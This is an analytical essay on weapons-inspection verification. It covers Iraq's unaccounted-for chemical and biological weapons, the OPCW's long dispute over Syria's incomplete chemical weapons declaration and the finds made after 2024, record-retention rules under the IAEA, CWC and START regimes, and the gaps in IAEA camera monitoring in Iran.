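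### Unaccounted for and still in existence

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled most of the information, and the resolutions required Iraq to disclose and the Commission to verify. The refusal was right, since accepting the demand would have rewarded any government that hid its weapons well. But UNSCOM's rule could leave Iraq with a duty it was unable to fulfil. If Iraq had really dumped the 1.5 tonnes of VX in the ground without a record, nothing it did later could prove the amount.

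Outside the Commission, many people treated an unaccounted-for weapon as one that Iraq still had. American intelligence agencies used the gaps in Iraq's accounting in their estimate before the 2003 war. A US Senate report quotes that estimate in a section titled *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*. The agencies noted that Iraq had admitted making 30,000 litres of biological agent, and that UNSCOM thought the output of anthrax and botulinum toxin could have been two to four times higher than Iraq claimed. UNSCOM's figure was an estimate of what Iraq might have produced by 1991. The growth media could not show whether Iraq had made that much or whether any was left in 2002.

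Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, was more careful. In a March 2003 speech to the Security Council, reprinted by the Acronym Institute, he said that Iraq needed above all to give credible accounts of the unaccounted-for items, or to present the items themselves, "if they exist". Iraq was by then trying harder. Arab News' *Iraq Disarmament Progresses as US Weighs Its War Options* (2003) reported that Iraqi technicians had dug up fragments of bombs that they said Iraq had destroyed. Iraqi officials also offered a method for verifying how much VX and anthrax they had disposed of. Blix estimated that the main remaining tasks would take months. The United States and its allies invaded later that month.

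After the invasion, the US defence secretary and the CIA's director commissioned the Iraq Survey Group to find out what had become of the weapons. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, mostly in July, and found no credible sign that it had resumed production. The searchers recovered only a small number of old munitions in 2004. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes the group's conclusion that Iraq's capability to make weapons of mass destruction was "essentially destroyed in 1991".

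This finding deserves more weight than Iraq's own claims. The group worked for 16 months in a country with no government able to obstruct it, and it reported to an administration that had gone to war expecting the opposite. Its last head, Charles Duelfer, had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman and knew the old files. The group still had no complete record of the destruction. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Duelfer relied partly on interrogations, and prisoners had reasons to deny that weapons remained. The searchers also expected to find more stray munitions. Their finding makes a large surviving stock very unlikely, but it does not settle every item in the 1999 accounts.

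The gap in the accounts had been weak evidence of hidden weapons all along, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a state has hidden its weapons or has destroyed them. A state that hides weapons will leave a gap in the accounts 95 percent of the time. If a state that destroys its weapons keeps good records, it will leave a gap perhaps 10 percent of the time. On finding a gap, the analyst should raise the chance of hidden weapons from 50 percent to 90:

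0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.90

Suppose a state that destroyed its weapons would also have destroyed its records, and so would leave a gap 90 percent of the time.

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

The same gap has now told the analyst almost nothing.

Iraq had also lied about its biological programme for four years, and in 1995 it was still importing guidance parts for banned missiles. This suggested that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep the option of rebuilding his weapons, and the Iraq Survey Group later found that he did hope to rebuild them once sanctions ended. The mistake was to treat signs of that intention, together with a gap in Iraq's accounts, as evidence of a stockpile.

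### Why missing records are so hard to replace

Excavated fragments can show the minimum number of weapons a state destroyed. To show that it destroyed everything, inspectors also need to know the maximum it could have had. The supplier's data gave this limit for the imported missiles, but inspectors had no such limit for Iraq's R-400 bomb, which it filled with chemical or biological agents. Iraq said that it had made 1,550 of the bombs and secretly destroyed more than 1,000, but the explosions had left about 500 too damaged to count. UNSCOM therefore asked what had happened to the bombs' parachute tail sections. If each bomb needed one tail and Iraq had obtained only 1,600 tails, it could not have made 1,900 bombs. Iraq provided the information, but inspections ended before anyone could finish checking it in the field.

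Some methods of destruction leave nothing to count. A melted casing looks like other scrap, and agent poured onto the ground breaks down in the soil. Iraq declared 550 mustard gas shells lost after the Gulf War and said it did not need to account for them because their contents would have degraded long ago. But inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells from a former storage site, and after seven years the agent was still 94 to 97 percent pure.

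UNSCOM had caught Iraq using forged papers to hide its biological programme, so any record that appeared after 1995 needed corroboration from other evidence. Iraq had destroyed the weapons and said that it had destroyed the records too, whereas South Africa destroyed its weapons papers but kept its uranium and plant records.

### A fair rule for closing the file

A fair rule would keep the burden of explanation on the state but ask only for evidence it could plausibly supply. The Security Council moved towards this in 1999, when Resolution 1284 required that the remaining tasks be "clearly defined and precise". UNMOVIC understood this as protecting Iraq from inspectors who might keep raising their demands. It grouped about 100 open issues into 29 clusters and listed what Iraq could do to resolve each one. It also conceded that nobody could list in advance every kind of evidence that might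 settle an issue.

The inspectors would also have to say how strong their evidence is for each item. UNSCOM did this for chemical weapons. It had high confidence in its accounts of items Iraq had presented for destruction, less for items lost in the bombing, and least for items destroyed secretly. Such grades help outsiders only if governments take the lowest grade to mean that nobody knows, rather than as a finding of guilt. Of about 28,600 filled munitions Iraq declared for January 1991, some 650, or 2 percent, fell into this uncertain group. The parties would need to agree beforehand how much uncertainty to tolerate for each weapon, since 600 missing empty rocket casings matter far less than 600 missing litres of anthrax.

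Where the past can't be settled, inspectors can watch for new production instead, but this is expensive. UNSCOM cost about $35 million a year, and it estimated that long-term monitoring would need a staff of over 350 and more than $75 million, not counting surveillance flights. Monitoring can also miss old weapons. UNSCOM had designed its missile monitoring on the assumption that Iraq would declare everything from the past, so the monitors were not assigned to search for old weapons.

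A lenient rule could reward states for destroying their records. A government could hide 1,000 shells, burn its production records, claim to have destroyed all its weapons and accept some cameras in its factories. The agreement would therefore have to treat unsupervised destruction of weapons or records as a breach in its own right, with a penalty such as extra years of intrusive inspection. The penalty should be heavy enough that a state is better off keeping its records, and inspectors should be free to reopen the case if new evidence appears. But the penalty should not depend on assuming that the weapons still exist.

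Under such a rule, the Council could have closed the file on imported missiles in 1997 and given the empty munitions a low priority. It would have had good reason to keep the VX and biological files open, because Iraq's accounts there lacked documents and also conflicted with physical evidence. Iraq would have faced more years of inspections on those two files even though, as far as anyone has since established, it no longer had the weapons.

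## Why was Syria's declaration still unsettled after twelve years?

The dispute over Syria's declaration was about what it left out, since inspectors had verified the destruction of everything on it. Iraq, by contrast, had blown up weapons with no inspector present and then could not prove it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. It also declared 27 production facilities and 26 locations connected with the programme.

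Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. The government had therefore dealt with everything it declared. But if it had actually held, say, 2,000 tonnes of chemicals, the 1,300 it declared would be only 65 percent of the stock, and inspectors would have reported the same results.

OPCW (2024) reports that 72,304 tonnes of declared stocks had been destroyed worldwide by July 2023. In the same year it said that Syria's declaration was not accurate and complete.

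### How the Declaration Assessment Team worked

Article III of the Convention gave Syria 30 days to declare its whole programme. The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team began checking the declaration in April 2014 and was still checking it ten years later. By September 2024 the team had held 28 rounds of talks with Syrian officials, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2024), one of the monthly reports from the OPCW's head to its Executive Council.

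The team tested the declaration by holding technical meetings with Syrian experts, interviewing people who had worked in the programme, taking samples at sites, and reading whatever documents Syria supplied. When the results did not fit the declaration, the team asked Syria to explain, and Syria could respond with an explanation, a document or an amended declaration. If the response was not good enough, the team recorded an outstanding issue, which it closed only when the evidence and the declaration agreed.

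The twenty-eighth round, in September 2024, was fairly typical. The team had taken samples at two declared sites in May, and it gave Syria the laboratory results. It also interviewed two senior officials of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a government research body whose laboratories the OPCW regularly inspects. Syria gave further explanations of older samples and handed over several documents.

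After ten years, the team had opened 26 issues (unrelated to the 26 declared locations) and resolved 7. The 19 still open involved large quantities of chemical agent and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that the OPCW had not verified. Syria had also amended its declaration 20 times, each time adding something it had left out.

Syria's twenty amendments made its declaration more complete in 2024 than in 2013, but they may not show that the system works. The OPCW describes them as a result of the team's work, so Syria, like Iraq before it, may have been admitting only what inspectors could already show.

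### Traces, a marker chemical and two cylinders

Two of the 19 open issues date from July 2024. The team had taken samples at two declared sites in September 2020 and April 2023, and laboratories found traces of chemical warfare agents or of substances that indicate them. The OPCW said the results could mean Syria had carried out full-scale development and production that it had not declared. The OPCW judged Syria's explanation insufficient but did not publish it.

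Such traces could have an innocent explanation. Chemists might have made a few grams for research, or workers might have brought in contaminated equipment from another site. As with the VX in Iraq's soil, the traces could not show how much agent there had been, so the team needed evidence about quantity, such as deliveries of ingredients, the size of the vessels, or the plant's daily logs.

In September 2024 Syria handed over original production logs from a former production facility. These were the right kind of record, but Syria had joined the Convention eleven years earlier, so it had either withheld the logs or failed to look for them. The OPCW also needed to check whether the logs were genuine and whether they matched the samples. The government fell less than three months later, and both questions were still open in May 2026.

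A second case came from separate inspections at Barzah, one of the research centre's sites, where a sample from November 2018 contained a chemical covered by item B.4 of the Convention's Schedule 2. That item covers chemicals in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to one small carbon group and no other carbon. Sarin and VX contain that bond, and it usually survives when they break down, so the chemical may be an ingredient or a remnant of nerve agent. It may also be harmless, since the item includes some flame retardants.

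If the chemical had come from ordinary industry, Syria could have shown an invoice, a label or a record of the experiment that used it. By September 2024, almost six years after the inspection, the OPCW had received nothing that resolved the question. In 2022, inspectors saw another chemical with both civilian and military uses at Barzah, and Syria had not established where it came from or what it was for.

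The third case concerns two chlorine cylinders used in an attack on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018. OPCW inspectors examined them in storage in November 2020. In July 2021 Syria reported that an attack on a former chemical weapons factory had destroyed them. The factory was 60 kilometres from the site where the inspectors had examined them.

The attack on the factory may well have happened, but it does not explain why the cylinders were there. Someone had moved evidence in a chemical weapons case without telling the inspectors, which broke continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where an item has been and what happened to it. Within a week the OPCW asked Syria to account for the move, but more than three years later it had received no reply. Even a truthful answer would have come too late for inspectors to examine the cylinders again.

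In all three cases, the team depended on the government under suspicion for the missing information. The team could take samples and ask questions, but Syria controlled the documents, the witnesses and the pace. The samples from September 2020 did not become a formal issue until three years and ten months later.

### The 2020 demand and the 2021 suspension

The OPCW's investigators also concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine during the civil war. Three of the attacks took place in March 2017, three years after Syria had supposedly given up its whole stock. Any sarin used after 2014 must have come from a hidden reserve or from new production, and Syria had declared neither.

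Chlorine is harder to deal with because a cylinder of it at a waterworks is legal and does not belong in the declaration. The same cylinder becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends to drop it on a town, and a list of chemicals does not show intent.

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used in the March 2017 attacks;
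- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, together with its production and related facilities;
- resolve every outstanding issue in its first declaration.

Syria did none of them. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* explains that Article XII of the Convention then allowed members to restrict the country's rights and, as a last step, refer the case to the United Nations. In April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote in the Conference and the Council. According to Diplomat Magazine's summary of the decision, the Conference reasoned that Syria's use of chemical weapons showed that it had failed to declare and destroy all of them.

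This was the first time the OPCW had imposed such a sanction on a member, according to AP (2026). Reuters (2026) calls it "largely symbolic", and the record supports that description, since Syria lost one vote among 193 but its duties and the inspections did not change. In September 2024 the OPCW reported that Syria had still not completed any of the three measures. Referral to the Security Council would have carried more weight, but Russia, Syria's ally, had a veto there.

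Syria would regain its suspended rights only after the OPCW's Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures. It made sense to impose this strict condition on a government that knew the answers and refused to give them.

### A new government that did not know what was missing

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and Syria's duties under the Convention passed to the government that replaced it. In February 2025 Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, visited Damascus and called the visit a reset after "eleven years of obstruction", according to UN Geneva (2025). Inspectors began visiting sites the following month.

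According to the OPCW's progress report for September 2025, the new authorities were willing to disclose but told the OPCW that they did not know enough to identify what their predecessors had left out. Inspectors who had studied the programme since 2014 knew more about it than the new government, which was now responsible for declaring it.

The Convention makes the state responsible for the declaration and the inspectors responsible for checking it. If inspectors find the sites, interpret the papers and tell the government what to write, the declaration is not a separate check, just as Iraq's revised warhead figures were not. Arias reminded members in November 2025 that the Convention keeps the two roles apart. In practice, Syria has had to declare items as searchers discover them, and the OPCW has had to look for independent confirmation in samples, interviews and documents.

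The OPCW has information that more than 100 locations besides the 26 Syria declared may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, including military facilities, airfields and research centres. If all of them were, Syria originally declared only about a fifth of its sites. The true share is probably higher, because the information amounts to suspicion and some of the locations will turn out to be irrelevant.

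By January 2026 inspectors had visited 15 suspected locations and thought that at least two might have to be declared, according to the OPCW's progress report for that month. By May they had visited a few more and thought the same of at least four. If between one in eight and one in four of 100 locations had to be declared, as these early visits roughly suggest, Syria would have to add about 13 to 25 to its declaration. The true share could be lower, since inspectors probably went to the most promising sites first, or higher, since laboratories were still analysing samples.

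Inspectors found signs of nerve agent in samples from April 2025 at a location Syria had never declared. At another place, decaying buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and a second round of samples in January 2026 showed another agent. The Convention's exemption for weapons buried before 1977 may cover the barrels, depending on when they were buried.

Some of the evidence was no longer available. In October 2025 the OPCW asked to interview 23 people connected with the old programme, and in January 2026 the authorities said that 11 of them were available. That same month, 75 undeclared cylinders turned out to be missing from a location near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its report for May, records that Syria had shared preliminary findings and that the OPCW was waiting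 for more. It does not identify the cylinders' contents.

The case resembles the one involving the two Douma cylinders, except that this time the government opened an inquiry and shared its early results. The OPCW had repeatedly asked Syria to leave declared and suspected sites undisturbed and to record anything moved to or from them. There are more than 100 such sites, some of them mined or damaged, and even a cooperative government may be unable to guard them all in a country recovering from 13 years of war.

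### Counting the 100,000 documents

Syria also gave the OPCW papers, though accounts differ on how many. On 13 October 2026 the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said Syria had handed over more than 100,000 official documents. AFP repeated the figure in the Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*, as did Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. On 23 November Raed al-Saleh, the minister for emergencies, told the Conference that Syria had supplied more than 100,000 pages, according to SANA, the Syrian state news agency.

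Both figures therefore come from Syrian ministers. The OPCW's monthly reports list smaller batches, which give a way to test them.

| Date | Papers the OPCW received or found |
|---|---|
| March 2025 to January 2026 | More than 6,000 documents, from the sites inspectors visited |
| 8 January 2026 | 25 pages |
| 15 January 2026 | 34 sealed boxes |
| 4 March 2026 | 3 sealed boxes, with more than 7,500 pages |
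| May 2026 | Thousands of pages, from undeclared sites |

The three boxes from March held about 2,500 pages each. If the 34 boxes from January were equally full, all 37 held about 92,500 pages, and the papers from the sites would bring the total to around 100,000. By contrast, 100,000 documents averaging three pages would fill 120 such boxes. More papers may have arrived after May, so a total of 100,000 documents is not impossible, but "pages" fits the OPCW's records much better than "documents".

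The number of documents matters less than their contents, as the papers from Iraq's chicken farm showed. OPCW staff have to scan and translate the Syrian papers before matching them to sites. Al-Shaibani also said that the old government had hidden or destroyed some of its records.

### The weapons found in May 2026 and the corrected declaration

Inspectors left Syria in March 2026 because of regional security threats. They returned in the spring, and in early May a team went to several undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets made for chemical weapons, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohammed Katoub, put the number of bombs and rockets at more than 70, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. He also listed raw ingredients for sarin and equipment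 for mixing and storing chemicals.

The find left no doubt that Assad's declaration was incomplete. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) distinguishes an incomplete declaration from a deliberately falsified one. Bad record-keeping could explain an overlooked bunker, but munitions, ingredients, equipment and files at several undeclared locations are very hard to explain that way, especially after the OPCW had spent ten years asking what was missing.

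The UN account in Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) goes too far in describing the discovery as closing a long-standing gap in Syria's accounts. Finding some of the missing weapons does not establish how many there were, and the OPCW's report on the find still listed 19 open issues, the same number as in September 2024. France was more careful, telling the Security Council that the extent of the hidden programme was only beginning to emerge, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

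On 15 June Syria corrected the declaration it had inherited. It added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. The Slovak news agency TASR's *Sýria začala ničiť pozostatky Asadovho programu chemických zbraní* reports that the munitions were empty and also mentions a newly found chemical used to make nerve agents. Defence24 counts three amendments, which brings the total since 2013 to at least 23. The new amendments differed from most earlier ones because the government had helped inspectors reach the evidence.

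### Restoring Syria's rights with the issues still open

The new government cooperated but could not meet the condition for getting Syria's rights back. The OPCW reported in late May 2026 that Syria had completed none of the three measures from 2020. The third required Syria to resolve all the outstanding issues, and the new government did not have the information to do that.

Members had already found a way around this. In November 2025 the Conference let the Executive Council decide whether to restore Syria's rights, "taking into account any progress made". The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. According to DW, 67 states sponsored the decision, and the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall.

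A reasonable objection to this is that the Conference had set a clear test, Syria had not passed it, and members changed the test. Another government under sanction might now hope to wait for a softer standard. Outsiders could also easily take the restored vote as a sign that Syria's declaration was settled.

The decision to restore Syria's rights still seems correct. The Conference imposed the sanction because the previous government withheld information, and keeping it would have punished the new government for secrets it did not know. Syria's duties remained in force, and the 19 issues remained unresolved. But the original test combined the state's cooperation with the completeness of its account. If the Conference had separated them in 2021, the Council could have restored the rights for cooperation without setting aside a condition about completeness.

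In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014, according to The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*. The bombs were empty, so the operation destroyed no chemical agent. If Katoub's figure for May is right, the operation left out nearly 30 other bombs and rockets. In July the Council had also approved plans to destroy material for making a nerve agent at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus.

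### What remained in late 2026

Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new head, went to Damascus in October. She said the most urgent task was to assess the sites that posed the greatest risk of weapons or materials spreading, and secure whatever remained there. On 24 November she told the Conference that there had been "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). But discoveries continued that month, when, according to SANA's account of the same speech, a team identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

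Syria's delegation asked for a joint roadmap and timetable for finishing the inspections and the destruction, so that the exceptional measures against Syria could end, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

Inspectors visited more than 20 locations between March 2025 and May 2026, a few of them already declared. At that pace, visiting the remaining suspected sites would take about six more years. Dallafior and Syrian ministers agreed to speed up the work, but Syria's UN envoy complained in September that Israeli attacks had disrupted some searches. In October Dallafior warned diplomats that late payments by member states, especially the United States, were leaving the OPCW short of money and that it might have to cut back its deployments to Syria.

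## What happens when records are kept for inspectors to read later?

Syria handed over original production logs eleven years after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, though Article III had not required it to keep them. Other agreements and some national laws require records to be kept for inspectors. These rules differ on who holds the records, how long they must be kept, and whether inspectors may take copies away.

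### Five years in the plant's own files

The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements follow a model known as INFCIRC/153. Under the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, a state must keep separate accounting and operating records for each "material balance area", a part of a plant where staff measure whatever goes in and comes out, and must retain them for at least five years. The operating records include the calibration of tanks and instruments, and a description of what staff did to find the cause and size of any accidental loss. Inspectors may examine all these records, but the clause on their powers does not mention copying.

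The state must also report any change in its stock to the IAEA within 30 days after the end of the month in which it happened, and report again within 30 days of each stock-taking. The agency holds these reports, but the records stay at the plant, so after five years the agency may have totals that it cannot trace to the original measurements. Suppose a plant reported in March 2021 that it had moved 20 kilograms of plutonium to waste. An inspector who doubted this in 2023 could ask for the measurement slips and the instrument's calibration records. By 2027 the plant may have shredded both.

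A five-year retention period is long enough for yearly checks but much too short for verifying past production. A study of Rocky Flats waste drums buried 25 to 41 years earlier more than tripled the estimate of the plutonium in them. In South Africa, inspectors could reconstruct the enrichment plant's output only because its managers had kept papers far longer than required.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments can impose the duty to keep records on their own chemical companies. The United States does so through Commerce Department rules, which appear in *Recordkeeping* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A company that files a declaration must keep all the papers it used to prepare the declaration. It must keep them for five years from the due date or the filing date, whichever is later. A plant open to inspection must also keep records of declared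 chemicals, their ingredients and their products moving into, around and out of the site. Inspectors must be able to read these records at the plant.

The rules cover the usual ways that records go missing. A company that sells a plant must keep any records it does not pass to the buyer, and must tell the government if it changes address. Companies may replace paper with digital copies only if the system logs who made each change and when, and nobody can alter the log afterwards. An older edition of the rules, the Department of Commerce's *Inspection of Records and Recordkeeping*, bars companies from destroying a record that an American agency has requested unless that agency agrees in writing.

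OPCW inspectors can read the records, but American officials control their access. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, inspectors receive documents through the American team that escorts them, and the team's leader decides whether a request is reasonable. The company must let American agencies copy the records, but the rules don't give OPCW inspectors the same right. A similar American rule, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Inspection of records*, lets IAEA inspectors review copies but not remove them from the site without American permission.

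The company must show OPCW inspectors records that go back at least to the start of the previous calendar year. For a visit in October 2026, that means records from January 2025 onward, a span of 22 months. These limits protect trade secrets, which is fair because most of the companies have never been involved with weapons. They also mean that an inspector who thinks of a new question after returning home can't check the documents again without arranging another visit.

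### Missile tapes that changed hands

Under START, by contrast, the side that recorded a missile test had to give the recording to the other side. A missile under test broadcasts measurements, called telemetry, such as its acceleration, its temperature and the moment each stage separates. A rival can use this telemetry to work out what the missile can do, including how many warheads it releases.

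Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the testing side had to deliver tapes of everything the missile had broadcast within 65 days of the test. The original limit was 50 days, and copies were acceptable. Each tape came with a summary that listed any period with a missing or poor recording and, where possible, explained it. The testing side also had to supply:

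- the format of the data, and the formulas for turning the signals into physical measurements;
- the times at which the missile released its warheads;
- a profile of the missile's acceleration, with at least five readings a second.

If the other side found a tape incomplete or unusable, it could complain. The testing side then had 45 days to explain the fault or send a better copy, according to the State Department's *Telemetry Protocol* (2002), though another edition gives 30 days.

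The negotiators also made sure that each side could play the other's tapes. Within 120 days of signing the treaty, each side had to demonstrate its tapes and playback machines. On request, it had to supply the machines, along with training and spare parts. Encryption would have made the tapes useless, so the protocol allowed it only for retired missile types and for at most two tests a year of one current type. Even then, it could cover only data from the front section after that section had separated.

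These tapes would have been hard to forge. The missile had already broadcast the data in flight, and the rival could have recorded some of the signal with its own receivers. The acceleration profile also had to match the path the rival's radars had tracked. Neither side could publish the data it received, which made the tapes easier to hand over.

New START required much less. The State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation explained in *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) that the treaty could be verified without telemetry, and the two sides exchanged recordings only in agreed amounts. Inside Defense reported that the United States later stopped sending them because Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty. This cut off new data, but neither side could take back recordings it had already delivered.

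### Iran keeps the recordings

In 2021 the IAEA and Iran tried a different arrangement. The IAEA's cameras made the record, Iran stored it, and the IAEA was to view it only if Iran returned to a political agreement.

That agreement was the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and much closer monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. INFCIRC/153 does not cover mining or ore processing, and because it tracks nuclear material, it applies little to workshops that make machine parts. The JCPOA covered these gaps. Inspectors could watch the production of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, through cameras in the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows. The rotor tube is the part that spins, and bellows are flexible joints between sections of tube. Inspectors who know how many of these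 parts a country has made can estimate how many centrifuges it could have built.

The United States announced its withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began dropping its own commitments a year later. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law to end the extra inspections. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, went to Tehran and on 21 February 2021 agreed a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" lasting up to three months. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records the terms. According to the Iran Primer, a reference site, Iran had to save the camera footage for those three months. The IAEA's device for measuring enrichment at the Natanz plant and its flow meter at a heavy water plant also kept recording.

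Iran could obey its new law because inspectors no longer saw the recordings, and the IAEA could use them to recover its continuity of knowledge if Iran later returned to the deal. For example, if the footage showed workers making 5,000 rotor tubes and scrapping 300, inspectors would expect to find 4,700 in centrifuges or in storage. If Iran declared only 4,000, it would have to explain the other 700.

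The first extension was already unclear. On 24 May, Grossi and Iran's nuclear chief agreed that the equipment would keep recording, and Iran would keep the data, until 24 June. Four days later, Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend the understanding but would keep the data for up to a month. It did not answer when the IAEA asked what would happen after 24 June. According to the IAEA's report of 7 September 2021, the agency then had to rely on informal indications from Iranian officials that the cameras were still running.

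IAEA cameras that do not send their data to Vienna need servicing at least every three months. That limit passed around 24 August without a visit. On 12 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could service the monitoring equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under IAEA and Iranian seals. Inspectors did this at every site but one between 20 and 22 September.

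The double seal meant neither side could open the recordings without the other finding out. But it could not stop Iran from refusing to hand them over or from destroying the box with the seals intact.

| Record | Who holds it | How long | What outsiders may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and operating records at a nuclear plant | The state or the plant's operator | At least five years | IAEA inspectors may examine them |
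| Papers behind an American chemical declaration | The company | Five years after filing or the due date | OPCW inspectors may read them through American escorts; American agencies may copy them |
| START test recordings | The testing side for up to 65 days, then the other side | No limit once delivered | The other side receives a full recording |
| Iranian camera recordings, 2021–22 | Iran, under seal | Until Iran returned to the JCPOA | Nothing before then |

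### The missing recording from Karaj

The exception in September was a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows. An explosion had hit the site on 23 June 2021, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran then took down the IAEA's four cameras there. It did not answer a letter of 9 July asking to check them, and it offered to show them to inspectors only on 30 August, after a second letter.

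Inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, more than ten weeks after the explosion. One was destroyed, one was badly damaged, and two looked intact. They recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without looking at the contents. The pieces they were shown did not include the destroyed camera's storage medium or recording unit.

In December 2021 Grossi showed journalists a camera of the same kind and told them that the recording was missing. An Iranian nuclear official replied that the June attack had destroyed the memory, according to *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. An explosion could destroy a memory unit but would normally leave fragments, and Iran had collected the pieces and kept them for ten weeks before any inspector saw them. Even if the explanation was true, it came too late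 for anyone to test, as with the chlorine cylinders from Douma.

The missing recording was probably short. The three-month limit ran out around 24 August, so inspectors had presumably last serviced the cameras in late May. The lost unit would then have held about a month of footage from one of the four cameras. The following months were a much bigger problem. Iran refused to let inspectors into the workshop on 26 September and allowed new cameras only in December, so the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had stood idle until then.

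If a workshop could make 10 rotor tubes a day, a 170-day gap in camera coverage would leave room for 1,700 unrecorded tubes. Iran was installing centrifuges at Natanz in groups of 174. If each machine needed one tube, 1,700 would be enough for nearly ten groups. Inspectors could lower that figure by checking how much raw material the workshop had bought or how many hours its machines had run, but they would need more of Iran's records. The uncertainty is also permanent, because every later total of centrifuge parts includes the unmonitored months.

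The IAEA judged that Iran's refusal of access was contrary to the terms of the 12 September statement. Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's envoy to the agency, answered that Karaj was outside the agreement because it was "still under security and judicial investigations", according to EA WorldView (2021). He added that Iran's decisions on monitoring equipment were political and that the agency should not treat them as an entitlement.

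The statement covered "the identified equipment", which leaves room for argument about whether it included cameras that Iran had already taken down. But inspectors had seen those cameras and asked to replace them before the statement was signed, so the IAEA had good reason to think they were included. Gharibabadi's second point was stronger. The extra cameras came from the JCPOA, not from Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran regarded that part of the deal as voluntary and kept the recordings only as long as it saw some advantage in doing so.

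### Twenty-seven cameras come down

Iran stopped seeing that advantage in June 2022. On 8 June the IAEA's Board censured it for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency it would remove the equipment installed under the JCPOA. By then the IAEA had 27 cameras in Iran under the deal, including some at new centrifuge workshops in Isfahan and Natanz. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that about 40 others stayed because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement covered them.

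Inspectors removed the first cameras on 9 June and left them, with their recordings, under IAEA seal at the sites. The equipment had run for more than 15 months, except at Karaj. In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), Grossi told the Board that because of the gap at Karaj, the agency could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about rotor tubes and bellows. He said that if the equipment was running again within three to four weeks, the agency might still be able to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the recordings. After a longer interruption, it would need much stricter inspections to do so.

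The imaginary workshop illustrates why the short deadline makes sense. In four weeks without cameras it could make 280 unseen tubes, which inspectors might be able to trace, but in a year it could make 3,650.

The IAEA was to read the recordings once Iran returned to the deal, but Iran did not return and the deal is now defunct, so the agency could not use even the recordings that survived. It never recovered the missing Karaj recording or learned for certain what the workshop did between June and December 2021. It also has no JCPOA footage of the centrifuge workshops for the period after the cameras came down.

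The arrangement was still better than switching the cameras off in February 2021. It kept most of the evidence intact for over a year while diplomats negotiated, and inspectors could have used that evidence if the talks had succeeded. But Iran could make the recordings lose their value in a few weeks by ending new recording, and the arrangement set no further penalty for doing so.

### Material at places Iran had not declared

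The censure that led Iran to remove the cameras concerned the older question of whether its declarations were correct and complete. Retained records did little to answer that question. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes the agency's efforts to clarify the matter with Iran, and nine months later the Board still had no credible explanation for the material at the three sites.

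On 12 June 2025 the Board went further and found that Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding appears in the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. The finding concerns Iran's account of its material and its failure to cooperate. The Board did not find that Iran had built a bomb, and Iran has long denied trying to develop one.

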